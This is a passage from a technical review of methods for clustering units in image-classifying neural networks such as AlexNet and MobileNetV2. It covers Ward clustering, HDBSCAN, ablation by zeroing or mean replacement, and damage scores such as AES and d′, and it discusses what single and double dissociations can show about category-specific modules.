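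The researcher does not have to choose the number of groups in advance, as *Classification of realisations of random sets* (2025) points out, because one tree contains a division into every possible number. This suits a procedure that repeats the ablation for different numbers of groups. Going from k to k + 1 groups splits one group and leaves the rest unchanged, so testing every number from 2 to 20 involves only 38 different groups. Separate mixture models for the same range would produce up to 209.

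Ward clustering never undoes a merge, so a point that joins the wrong group early stays there, even if a later merge moves the group's centre far from it. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, describe the sequence of merges as a good but not optimal way to keep the total squared distance low.

Murtagh and Legendre also warn that programs disagree about what "Ward" means. Two functions in the statistical language R gave different trees for the same table of distances, because one expected squared distances and the other squared them itself. To save time, both calculate the distance from a newly merged group to any other group c from values they already have:

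D(a∪b, c) = [(n_a + n_c) D(a, c) + (n_b + n_c) D(b, c) − n_c D(a, b)] / (n_a + n_b + n_c)

This gives Ward's tree only if D starts as the squared distance. With unsquared distances it still produces a well-formed tree, but not Ward's, and nothing in the output reveals the error. This mistake is easy to make with correlations. For standardised profiles, 1 − r is proportional to the squared distance, so it can go directly into a function that expects squared distances, but a function that squares its input needs √(1 − r).

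Heights also differ between programs. D starts as the whole squared distance rather than half of it, so every height is twice the increase in the within-cluster sum of squares. Some programs then take the square root. The merge that increases the sum of squares by 21.25 may appear as 42.5 or 6.52.

Ward clustering merges the two groups with the smallest squared distance after multiplying it by n_a n_b / (n_a + n_b), which is small when either group is small. For five rare units at a squared distance of 100 from a group of 5,000, the result is about 500. For two groups of 5,000 at a squared distance of 1 from each other, it is 2,500. Ward clustering would therefore merge the five distinctive units into the large group before merging the two nearly identical groups. It tends to produce compact groups of fairly similar size, which is a drawback if only a few units in the network respond specifically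 to animals.

An outlier can also occupy a group by itself, forcing other units to merge. Suppose the network has a seventh unit at (9, 9), which responds strongly to everything. Joining it to the mixed pair would increase the within-group sum of squares by 24.17, more than the 21.25 from joining the mixed pair to the animate pair. When the researcher asks for three groups, the seventh unit is now alone in one and the mixed pair has merged with the animate pair, although neither pair has changed.

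In simulations, Dalmaijer and colleagues found that Ward clustering and k-means gave very similar results. Ward clustering is therefore preferable for this procedure because it produces a tree, not because it is more accurate.

### HDBSCAN

Mixtures and Ward clustering assign every unit to some group, even if the data contain no natural groups. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, distinguish this kind of partitioning from clustering proper, which can leave points out. Their preferred method, HDBSCAN, searches for regions where points are dense and labels isolated points "noise". It has five steps:

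1. Find each point's core distance, which is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. The researcher chooses m. A small core distance indicates a dense region.
2. Replace the distance between each pair of points with their mutual reachability distance, the largest of three numbers: the two core distances and the ordinary distance between the points.
3. Connect all the points with the set of links that has the smallest total mutual reachability distance, known as a minimum spanning tree.
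4. Remove the links from longest to shortest, so that the points fall apart into smaller and smaller pieces. If a break leaves at least two pieces of the minimum cluster size or more, count it as a true split. If it leaves only one, that piece continues the old cluster, and the points outside it drop out.
5. Choose the set of non-overlapping clusters that persists over the widest range of densities.

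The second step keeps points in sparse regions far from all other points. Without it, a few stray points between two dense regions could join those regions into one cluster.

To score persistence, McInnes and Healy use λ, which is one divided by the distance at which a link breaks, so a higher λ corresponds to a higher density. The stability of a cluster C is

stability(C) = Σ (λ at which the point leaves C − λ at which C appears)

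with the sum taken over the points in C. A cluster scores well if it has many points that stay together while the density threshold rises.

In the six-unit example, m is 1, not counting a unit as its own neighbour, and the minimum cluster size is 2. The links within the mixed, animate and inanimate pairs are 1, 1.41 and 1.41 long. A link of 3.61 connects the mixed pair to the animate pair, and one of 4.24 connects it to the inanimate pair. Removing the longest link separates the inanimate pair at a λ of 1/4.24, or 0.24. Removing the next longest separates the other two pairs from each other at 0.28.

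| Cluster | Points | λ at which it appears | λ at which it breaks up | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate and mixed together | 4 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Animate pair | 2 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Mixed pair | 2 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Inanimate pair | 2 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The animate and mixed pairs have a total stability of 2.30 as separate clusters and only 0.17 as a single cluster, so HDBSCAN keeps them apart and returns three clusters. Ward clustering can also give the three pairs, but only if the researcher asks for three groups. In this example, HDBSCAN gives what the researcher needs, an animate group without the mixed units.

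However, this result changes if m is 2 instead of 1, because each core distance then has to reach outside the unit's own pair. The core distances rise to between 3.61 and 5.66, and the pairs no longer look dense. The outer animate and inanimate units drop out one at a time, and no break leaves two pieces with two units each. A program that does not accept the whole data set as a cluster would then label all six units as noise. In general, HDBSCAN has difficulty finding a group with no more than m units. *FISHDBC* (2019) reports that the inventors of HDBSCAN suggest using the same number for both settings, usually counting a point as its own first neighbour. This leaves only one number to choose, but the choice matters just as much.

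Neither setting fixes the number of clusters. The procedure requires comparing different numbers, so an experimenter has to vary the settings and accept whatever number results.

The noise label is useful when a unit really is an outlier. The unit at (9, 9) has a core distance of 5.66, so it drops out first and leaves the three pairs intact. But according to *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019), HDBSCAN derives from a version of the older DBSCAN algorithm that labels points on the border of a cluster as noise. This could be a serious drawback for ablation, because a unit labelled noise belongs to no cluster and the experimenter never switches it off. If that unit can do the same job as the units in a nearby cluster, it could hide the cluster's role. Removing all the noise units as one extra group would show whether they matter together, but not which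 cluster they support.

HDBSCAN allows clusters of any shape, including a long chain. Suppose the network has units at (9, 1), (8, 2), (7, 3) and so on down to (1, 9). Each is 1.41 from the next, and no gap separates the animate end from the inanimate end. HDBSCAN would find one cluster at most, and removing it would harm both categories. Ward clustering would cut the chain into a more animate part and a more inanimate part. The cut would be arbitrary, but removing one of the parts could still harm one category more than the other. If units vary continuously in what they respond to, a method that leaves them undivided is less useful for this procedure, even if it describes the data accurately.

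Many columns are also a problem for HDBSCAN, because the distances between points become more alike. The core distances then differ little, so dense regions hardly stand out. In simulations with 15 measurements by Dalmaijer and colleagues, HDBSCAN recovered the true groups well only after UMAP had reduced the data to two dimensions. UMAP gives each point a new, shorter profile and tends to keep near neighbours together. Dalmaijer and colleagues suspect that without this step, HDBSCAN assigned only the dense centre of each group and left out many points.

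Reducing the number of columns before density-based clustering has also worked well on image classifiers. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 ways of grouping the images that a network gets wrong, using failures with known causes. The best applied UMAP and then DBSCAN. With the best combinations, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster had the same cause. The study clustered images rather than units, and DBSCAN uses a fixed distance, whereas HDBSCAN considers every distance. A ready-made tool described in *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) also applies UMAP before HDBSCAN. Suresh and Carter do not report reducing the number of columns, and without that step HDBSCAN seems the least promising of their three methods.

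### How compression affects each method

The consequences of clustering summary points instead of units depend on what each algorithm calculates, and for Ward clustering they are easy to correct.

Ward's merge cost depends only on the number of units in each group and on the groups' centres. If the researcher starts each summary point with its true number of units as n, the cost of every later merge is exactly what it would be for the original units. Murtagh and Legendre note that the formula works with arbitrary weights. Starting every summary point at n = 1 instead can put the merges in the wrong order:

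| Possible merge | Squared distance | Cost with true counts | Cost with every count set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points of 50 units each | 4 | 100 | 2 |
| Two points of 2 units each | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |

With the true counts, the two small points merge first. Without them, the two large ones do.

The counts can also change which pair the mixed pair joins. Suppose the six profiles are summary points, and each animate point represents 20 units, each mixed point 10 and each inanimate point 2. Joining the mixed and animate pairs now increases the within-cluster sum of squares by (40 × 20 / 60) × 21.25, or 283. Joining the mixed and inanimate pairs increases it by only (4 × 20 / 24) × 28.25, or 94, so Ward clustering joins those two. Without the counts, the mixed pair joins the animate pair, and an experimenter who ignored them would remove the mixed units with the animate group.

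A mixture model misestimates each component's share of the units if it ignores how many units each summary point represents. Suppose k-means condenses 900 nearly identical units into 10 summary points and 100 varied units into 90. The correct shares are 90% and 10%, but a model that counts each summary point once would estimate 10% and 90%. It would then give a unit that fits both components equally well a 10% probability of belonging to the larger group, instead of 90%.

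Compression also makes the clouds too narrow, because it discards the spread of the units around their summary points. If the units have an average squared distance of 4 from their summary points, and the summary points have an average squared distance of 6 from the cloud's centre, the units' average squared distance from that centre is 10. A model fitted to the summary points alone would use 6 and produce overconfident memberships.

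The researcher can correct much of this by keeping three quantities for each summary point: the number of units, the sum of their profiles and the sum of their squared profiles. *Data Bubbles for Non-Vector Data*, by Zhou and Sander, describes an earlier method that uses these quantities to speed up both k-means and EM. Fitting a diagonal covariance matrix requires a separate sum of squares for each image, and fitting a full matrix also requires the sums of products between images. Once the model is fitted, one more expectation step gives the probabilities for all 658,272 units, so a unit need not inherit the membership of its summary point.

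For HDBSCAN the damage is harder to repair, because the method depends on density and k-means changes density. Koyuncu (2020), in *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center*, gives the standard result for a large number of optimally placed centres. If the original points have density f in d dimensions, the density of the centres is proportional to

f^(d/(d+2))

In two dimensions the exponent is ½, so a region with 100 times the density of units has only 10 times the density of summary points.

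However, the exponent approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, so the flattening may be milder for activation profiles than in two dimensions. The image collections that He and colleagues tested needed between 22 and 71 dimensions to capture most of their variation. If activation profiles need a similar number, a 100-fold difference in density would shrink to between 68-fold and 88-fold. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula describes the limit of very many centres in perfect positions, and ten units per centre is far from that limit.

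If HDBSCAN ignores how many units each summary point represents, a minimum cluster size of 20 points could mean 20 units or several thousand. A compact group of 150 units that k-means reduced to 15 points would be too small to count as a cluster, while a group of 25 points that represent one unit each would be large enough.

Abduaziz, Kim and Shin (2024), in *Dynamic data summarization for hierarchical spatial clustering*, give two reasons why such methods quickly deteriorate on summaries. The summaries represent unequal numbers of points, and their centres are a poor guide to the distances between the original points. Two broad summary points may have distant centres even though their outermost units are very close together. This second problem affects HDBSCAN but not Ward clustering, whose objective never uses the distances between original points.

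The remedy that both Abduaziz and colleagues and Zhou and Sander describe is the data bubble. Each bubble records a centre, the number n of points it represents, its extent, and an estimate of how close together the points are. The extent is the root of the average squared distance between pairs of points in the bubble. If the points are evenly spread, the distance from one of them to its k-th nearest neighbour is about

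(k/n)^(1/d) × extent

The algorithm uses these estimates to correct the core distances, and it measures cluster size in original points. Zhou and Sander also correct the distance between bubbles that do not overlap, by subtracting both extents from the distance between centres and adding each bubble's typical nearest-neighbour distance. If the centres are 10 apart, the extents are 3 and 4, and both nearest-neighbour distances are 0.5, the corrected distance is 10 − 3 − 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.

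Bubbles are less informative in many dimensions, because the number of units in a bubble hardly affects the estimated distances between neighbours. For a bubble with 100 units and an extent of 2, the estimated distance to the tenth neighbour is 0.63 in two dimensions and 1.91, almost the full extent, in 50 dimensions.

Another option is to change the compression step. *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024) argues that if all summary points must represent equal shares of the data, their best positions follow the original density instead of flattening it. K-means with equal-sized clusters would therefore suit HDBSCAN better, though it would sometimes have to group dissimilar units to fill a cluster.

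It may also be possible to skip the compression. McInnes and Healy's method uses a search tree to find neighbours without comparing every pair of points, and they expect its running time to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The method works best with few columns. The upper bound they cite for the neighbour search's running time includes the sixteenth power of a constant that measures how quickly neighbours accumulate as the search radius grows, so doubling the constant multiplies the bound by 65,536. Clustering AlexNet's channels instead of its individual units is simpler, since that table needs no compression.

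### The three methods compared

For Suresh and Carter's procedure, Ward clustering with the true counts looks like the best starting point. It handles summary points without approximation, assigns every unit to a group, and produces a single tree that can be cut to give each number of clusters to be tested. HDBSCAN would be a useful check after reducing the number of columns, because a group that both methods find is less likely to result from the assumptions of either.

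| | Gaussian mixture | Ward clustering | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about groups | Each is a bell-shaped cloud | Members are close to a common centre | Each is a dense region with sparser surroundings |
| Settings | Number of components, form of covariance, start, cut-off for ablation | Number of groups or height of the cut | Neighbour count m, minimum cluster size |
| Shape favoured | Ellipses, or spheres if the covariance is spherical | Compact groups of fairly similar size | Any shape, including long chains |
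| Output | A probability for each unit and group | A tree, with each unit in one group at any cut | Clusters and unassigned "noise" |
| Information needed from each summary point | Count, centre and spread | Count and centre | Count, centre, extent and neighbour distances |
| Main risk for ablation | False certainty with many images | Small, distinctive groups absorbed early | Backup units left out as noise |
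| Result for the six units | With two components, the mixed units are 92% and 98% animate | With two groups, the mixed pair joins the animate pair | Three pairs if m is 1, no clusters if m is 2 |

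## Removing a cluster and measuring the damage

The measured damage from removing a cluster depends on what replaces each unit's activation and how the experimenter scores the network's answers. Suresh and Carter say only that they stopped a cluster "from participating in the classification process", and they report the damage as reductions in sensitivity.

### Switching off a group

Researchers usually remove a cluster with a mask, a list with a 0 for each unit in the cluster and a 1 for every other unit. The program multiplies each layer's activations by the mask before passing them to the next layer. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), a later study that Carter also co-wrote, added such masks to AlexNet and three other trained networks.

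Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, set a unit's incoming weights and bias to zero instead of masking its output. In AlexNet the two methods have the same effect, because the ReLU of zero is zero. In MobileNetV2 they may not, because batch normalisation rescales a filter's output x to γ(x − μ)/σ + β before the ReLU, with fixed values of γ, μ, σ and β for each channel. If μ is −2, γ and σ are 1 and β is 0, a filter with zero weights produces a constant activation of 2 rather than 0.

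Zero is also not the only possible replacement:

| Method | New activation of each unit in the cluster |
|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 |
| Mean replacement | The unit's average activation over a reference set of images |
| Resampling | The unit's activation on another image, chosen at random |

Zeroing a cluster can do damage that has little to do with the information the cluster carries. Suppose a later unit adds up the activations of 100 units and has a bias of −190. The sum varies between 180 and 220 from image to image, so the later unit's activation varies between 0 and 30. If the experimenter zeroes 20 of the 100 units, each of which has an activation of about 2 on every image, the sum falls by about 40, to between 140 and 180, and the later unit stays at zero for every image. The 20 units carried almost no information about the image, but the later unit depended on their steady contribution.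 Mean replacement would restore the missing 40 and keep the later unit working.

Zero is an ordinary output for one unit after a ReLU, but the later layers may never have received zeros from several thousand related units at once during training. AlexNet's designers used dropout in its two dense layers, so the layers that follow them were trained with some inputs missing. The designers did not use dropout in the convolutional layers, which contain nearly all the units.

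Mean replacement has its own drawback, because it may harm both categories even when the cluster responds to only one. Suppose every unit in a cluster has an activation of 10 on animate images and 0 on inanimate ones, so the mean over a balanced reference set is 5. Zeroing lowers the activations on animate images by 10 and changes nothing on inanimate images. Mean replacement lowers them by 5 on animate images and raises them by 5 on inanimate ones. Zeroing is therefore more likely to produce a deficit in only the category the cluster responds to. The reference set matters too, since a set with nine animate images for every inanimate one would give a mean of 9.

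Resampling gives each unit only values that it takes on real images. If all the units in the cluster take their values from the same donor image, they also keep their usual pattern relative to one another. The choice of donor determines what information the network loses. For a photograph of an animal, a donor from the same super-category removes information about which animal it is but keeps the signal that it is an animal. A donor from the other super-category supplies a false signal. Resampling reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but doesn't eliminate it, because the later layers may receive a combination that never occurred in training, such as a cat's activations in the cluster and a sofa's everywhere else.

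Researchers who model brain damage face the same choice. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) found that these researchers had removed units or connections, scaled connection weights, and added noise to weights or activations, often assuming these methods were equivalent. That assumption needs testing in image classifiers as well. A deficit that appears with both zeroing and mean replacement is more convincing than one that appears only with zeroing.

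### Removing some positions of a channel

When a cluster contains only part of a channel, the experimenter needs to mask the activations, because setting the filter's weights to zero would remove the whole channel.

The rest of the channel still responds and can often make up for the loss. AlexNet applies max pooling after three of its convolutional layers, which passes on only the largest activation in each 3 × 3 block of positions. If the largest activation in a block is 9 and the next largest is 8, removing the unit with the 9 lowers the pooled value only to 8. Removing scattered positions may therefore have little effect, even in a channel that the network depends on.

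Removing a solid block of positions from a channel leaves the network unable to detect that channel's pattern in one part of the picture. If the animals in the test photographs are mostly in the centre and the furniture often extends to the edges, removing the central positions could harm recognition of animals more than furniture simply because of where the animals appear. The experimenter can check for this by shifting the photographs sideways and measuring again.

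Zeroing activations can also create patterns that are not in the image. Suppose a filter in the next layer detects vertical boundaries by subtracting the activation at one position from the activation to its left. In a uniform area where both activations are 6, the filter outputs 0. Zeroing the right-hand activation changes the output to 6, as if the image contained a boundary there.

### Scores for the damage

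Sensitivity is the share of a category's images that the network classifies correctly. Because the network has 1,000 labels, this can be scored in two ways. Strict scoring counts a photograph of a husky as correct only if the network labels it "husky", while lenient scoring accepts any animate label, such as "wolf" or "goldfish". Suresh and Carter do not report which they used. They report reductions in sensitivity of 0.6 to 0.8. If these are absolute, a drop of 0.8 requires an initial sensitivity of at least 0.8, but AlexNet gives the exact label only about 60% of the time. They probably used lenient scoring or images that AlexNet classifies unusually well.

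With sensitivity S as the measure of performance, the deficit is D = S_before − S_after and the performance gap is G = D_animate − D_inanimate. The relative deficit is the share of the original sensitivity that the network has lost:

R = D / S_before

Other scores use the separate labels. Meyes and colleagues define an ablation effect selectivity index (AES), which has the same form as the class selectivity index but uses damage in place of activation:

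AES = (Δ_max − Δ_rest) / (Δ_max + Δ_rest)

Δ_max is the largest change in accuracy for any one class, and Δ_rest is the average change for the other classes. The index is defined as 0 when its denominator is 0. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) uses the range of the class-wise drops in accuracy, which is the largest drop minus the smallest.

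An invented network with four labels and 100 test images of each shows how to calculate them. The scoring is strict, and both Δ_max and Δ_rest are drops in accuracy:

| Label | Correct before | Correct after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Dog | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Sofa | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| Chair | 50 | 35 | 15 |

Animate sensitivity falls from 85% to 40%, a deficit of 45 points, or 53% of its original value. Inanimate sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%, a deficit of 10 points, or 17%. The performance gap is 45 − 10 = 35 points. The largest drop is 60 points and the other three average 16.7, so the AES is (60 − 16.7) / (60 + 16.7), or 0.56. The range between the largest and smallest drops is 60 − 5 = 55 points.

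Hayne and colleagues measure the damage by how far the correct label falls in rank. For each image, they rank the labels from highest score to lowest and count how many places the correct one drops after the ablation, then average over the images of a class. In the example, suppose "cat" came second for the ten cats misclassified before the ablation, so that its average rank was 1.1. If it comes second for all 70 cats misclassified afterwards, the average is 1.7, a fall of 0.6. If it comes last for all 70, the average is 3.1, a fall of 2. Accuracy is the same in both cases, although the network ranks the correct label much lower in the second.

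In AlexNet, removing one group in the third convolutional layer lowered the correct label by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking for images of bookcases. For juncos, which are small birds, no group lowered it by more than 60. These figures may understate the damage to juncos relative to bookcases. About 60 of ImageNet's labels are birds, so a network that could still recognise a bird but not which kind might rank "junco" below all the other birds and lose only about 60 places.

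### Where the scores disagree

The next table gives sensitivities in five invented experiments. The AES calculation uses the two super-categories as the only classes. The relative gap is the relative animate deficit minus the relative inanimate deficit.

| Experiment | Animate | Inanimate | Gap | Relative gap | AES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal baselines | 90 → 60 | 40 → 10 | 0 | −42 | 0 |
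| Inanimate near chance (50%) | 95 → 50 | 55 → 50 | 40 | 38 | 0.8 |
| Tiny effect | 80 → 79 | 80 → 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large damage to both | 80 → 20 | 80 → 50 | 30 | 38 | 0.33 |
| One category improves | 80 → 70 | 80 → 88 | 18 | 23 | 9 |

With unequal baselines, the performance gap is zero even though the network has lost a third of its correct animate answers and three-quarters of its correct inanimate ones. The gap is the better score for comparing how many correct answers were lost in each category, and the relative deficit is better for comparing the fraction lost.

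The experiment near chance is more deceptive. After the ablation, the network performs at chance on both categories, so the 40-point gap between the deficits is not evidence for an animate group. The inanimate deficit is smaller only because inanimate accuracy was already close to chance before the ablation. Dividing each deficit by the distance between the baseline and chance gives 45/45 for the animate category and 5/5 for the inanimate one, so both lost 100% of their above-chance accuracy.

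The chance level depends on how answers are scored. A network that picked labels at random would be right about 0.1% of the time under strict scoring, which accepts only the exact label out of ImageNet's 1,000. Under lenient scoring, which accepts any label from the correct category, it would be right for about 40% of animate images and 60% of inanimate ones, because 398 of the labels are animals. Lenient scoring therefore needs a separate chance level for each category.

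The AES measures how concentrated the damage is, not how large it is. A loss of one image in a hundred scores 1, while the loss of most animate recognition and much of inanimate recognition scores 0.33. The index also becomes unstable when one category improves, because the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel. Class selectivity avoids this problem because activations after a ReLU are never negative, whereas changes in accuracy can be. Meyes and colleagues found units whose removal improved recognition of a class. They rescaled positive and negative scores separately, which keeps the colours on a map readable but makes scores hard to compare between networks.

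The range has a different weakness when there are many classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. The range depends on only the two most extreme of the 1,000 classes, and some classes will look extreme by chance.

The drop in overall accuracy and the range of the drops across classes can disagree in practice. Hod and colleagues grouped the channels of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, by the correlation of their activations. Removing one of these groups from a layer reduced overall accuracy by roughly 30% more, on average, than removing random channels did, but the range of the drops across classes was about 25% smaller. The groups therefore looked important by the first measure, but less specific to particular classes than random sets by the second.

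### Response bias

Response bias also distorts sensitivity, and none of these scores corrects for it. A damaged network that answers "inanimate" to almost everything will get almost every animate image wrong and almost every inanimate image right. It will seem to have a severe, selective deficit for animate images, even if it can no longer tell the two categories apart.

Psychologists separate these possibilities by counting false alarms, which in this case are inanimate images that the network labels as animate. From the hit rate (the animate sensitivity) and the false-alarm rate they calculate

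d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A d′ of zero means that the network labels animate and inanimate images as animate equally often. The following figures are invented and use lenient scoring:

| Network | Hits | False alarms | Inanimate sensitivity | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 10% | 90% | | 2.56 |
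| Answers shifted towards "inanimate" | 50% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 2.56 |
| "Inanimate" to almost everything | 5% | 5% | 95% | 90 | 0 |

The network with shifted answers distinguishes the categories as well as the intact one, but it requires more evidence before giving an animate label. That shift alone produces a performance gap of nearly 50 points. The network that gives the same answer to almost everything has an even larger gap and can no longer distinguish the categories at all. Neither ablation removed knowledge of animals while leaving knowledge of furniture in place.

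Zeroing a cluster could easily shift the network toward inanimate answers. If the cluster adds about the same amount to the scores of all animate labels on every image, removing it lowers those scores, and the network picks inanimate labels when the decision is close. The experimenter can test for this by adding a constant to the animate scores until the damaged network gives animate answers as often as the intact one did. If the deficit disappears, it was a bias. The experimenter can also use a measure that does not depend on a threshold, such as the probability that a random animate image gets a higher total animate score than a random inanimate one.

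Under lenient scoring, the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the inanimate sensitivity, so a reader can calculate d′ from both sensitivities. This is impossible under strict scoring, which counts a sofa labeled "chair" and a sofa labeled "poodle" as errors, although only the "poodle" label is a false alarm. A paper that uses strict scoring therefore has to report false alarms separately, ideally with a table showing which labels replaced which.

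Suresh removed a group of units from MobileNetV2 and found an animate deficit of 71.8% and an inanimate deficit of −5.13%, which means that inanimate performance improved slightly. A shift towards inanimate answers would produce the same pattern, and Suresh does not report false alarms, which would help detect such a shift. All four deficits in the abstract are multiples of 1/39, so if there were 39 test images per category, the improvement amounts to two images. Removing another group produced an inanimate deficit of 79.49% and an animate deficit of 25.64%. Bias explains that result less completely, because a shift towards animate answers would not by itself reduce animate performance.

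### What a selective deficit proves

If a deficit remains after these checks, the network needs the group to recognise the category as well as it did before. This conclusion applies only to that trained network, those test images and that method of switching units off. Another AlexNet trained from different starting weights would have different units, and zeroing might cause a deficit that mean replacement would not. A lack of harm is even weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the group, because other units may compensate for its removal.

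Even if removing a cluster reliably harms only one category, we still don't know what the cluster does. Suppose most of the animals in the test set stand on grass, and the cluster responds to grass. Removing it would harm recognition of animals but not furniture, although no unit in it responds to an animal. Photographs of dogs on carpets and chairs on lawns would show that the cluster responds to grass rather than animals, but ordinary test sets contain few of them.

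Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this kind of inference on a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console and disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, checking whether the processor could still start three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. By the usual reasoning, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

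The processor has no transistors dedicated to a single game. Its transistors form parts of simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and removing one makes a single game fail if that game needs the circuit and the other two do not. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games. Similarly, a group of units that AlexNet needs for animals but not for furniture might detect fine texture, and a test with brick walls and woven baskets might show that it matters for them too.

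The comparison has limits, some of which Jonas and Kording raise. They warn against generalising from processors to brains, which are much more redundant. They also accept that removing larger pieces of circuitry, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, though they would not count this as understanding. Clusters of units are closer to those larger pieces than to single transistors. An image classifier also learns its weights from labelled categories, so units that serve one category are more plausible there than in a general-purpose processor. The experiment shows that the inference can fail, but it does not measure how often this happens in trained networks.

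Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had performed a single operation repeatedly. For an image classifier, that would mean using test images that differ in only one respect. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a more hopeful approach, in which researchers would work out separately what each module does, then use the wiring diagram to see how the modules fit together. The obstacle it identifies is that nobody knows what the brain's modules are. AlexNet's wiring is fully known, but the ablations are still needed to test whether clusters of units with similar responses are the right modules.

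### Single and double dissociations

When damage impairs one ability much more than another, neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) explains why a single dissociation is weak evidence for separate systems. A person with an injured knee may walk normally but be unable to run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it.

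Categories can differ in the same way. If the correct label leads its nearest rival by 5 points for typical furniture but by only 1 point for typical animals, a removal that cuts every lead by 2 points would cause errors on animals and hardly any on furniture. When Meyes and colleagues removed a random half of the channels in the first layer of a small network that recognises handwritten Japanese characters, accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points for one character and by 0.4 for another. The correlations between a class's errors before ablation and its loss of accuracy afterwards were 0.6, 0.48 and 0.26 in three networks, but with only ten classes in each network, none was statistically significant.

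In a double dissociation, one patient has trouble mainly with task 1 and another mainly with task 2. The equivalent in a network is one cluster whose removal mainly harms performance on animate images and another whose removal mainly harms performance on inanimate ones. This pattern can't be explained simply by one category always being more fragile than the other.

Some double dissociations can still come from a single shared system, as Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains. Two invented pairs of clusters show the difference:

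| Pair | Cluster removed | Animate sensitivity afterwards | Inanimate sensitivity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80% | 60% |
| | B | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | C | 30% | 85% |
| | D | 85% | 30% |

Removing cluster A has the opposite effect to removing cluster B, but removing B is worse for both categories. If animate recognition survives mild damage but collapses under heavier damage, while inanimate recognition declines steadily, different amounts of damage to one shared resource would produce both results. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. Such an artefact cannot explain clusters C and D, because neither removal leaves the network better at both categories than the other does. The MobileNetV2 deficits have the same form as those from C and D, although response bias remains a possible explanation for the animate group.

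In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) argues that even a strong double dissociation does not imply separate modules. He damaged a network that reads words aloud by way of their meaning. The network had no separate components for concrete words such as "dog" and abstract words such as "fact". Damaging the connections that lead from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damaging the connections that refine a word's meaning mainly impaired concrete ones.

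*Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, such as "has legs", so the network made better use of the connections among those features when processing them and depended less on the connections from the letters. It used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but in different proportions. An experimenter who saw only the deficits might wrongly conclude that the network had one module for abstract words and another for concrete words.

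Plaut also found that random damage to the same set of connections could impair mainly concrete words in some cases and mainly abstract words in others. Malharin and colleagues looked for this in a simpler network with no hidden layer. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. The replication was only partial, because damage to the connections among features of meaning impaired only concrete words. The test was also lenient, since it could count a copy as showing the opposite deficit even if its performance on the two kinds of word differed only slightly.

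If the effects of random damage vary between lesions, some lesions will favour each category by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this argument using a single-route network, and describes its apparent double dissociations as the tails of a bell curve. Suppose the performance gap after random damage averages zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 such lesions, the largest gap in each direction would typically be about 32 points.

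Bullinaria disputes how far the argument goes. In his simulations with Chater, networks whose units all shared the work produced only single dissociations, once the networks were large enough that no individual unit acted as a module. He attributes the apparent conflict with Plaut mainly to terminology. Plaut's two sets of connections did different jobs, so on a loose definition they were modules, though not for concrete and abstract words. Bullinaria also reports an exception, in which damage spread across a whole network can produce a genuine double dissociation between common words with irregular pronunciations and rare words with regular ones, because frequency protects the first group and regularity protects the second.

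Both positions are compatible with treating a strong double dissociation as good evidence that two clusters contribute differently, but poor evidence that each is dedicated to the category it affects. Chater rejects double dissociation as a general rule for discovering structure, and recommends judging each deficit against particular theories and alongside other evidence. Even a single dissociation can then be useful. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, which is hard to explain under certain models of reading.

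Ablation tests whether the network needs a group, and a useful further test is to remove everything else and see whether the group is enough. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) develops a way to extract the connections that a network uses for each output category. *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) prunes AlexNet by removing connections and reports sparse circuits that still classify accurately, with animate and inanimate routes emerging in them. If a network needed a cluster to recognise animals, and could still recognise them with most of the other units removed, that cluster would be a much stronger candidate for an animate module than one that had passed only the ablation test.

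## Choosing the number of clusters by the cross-validated performance gap

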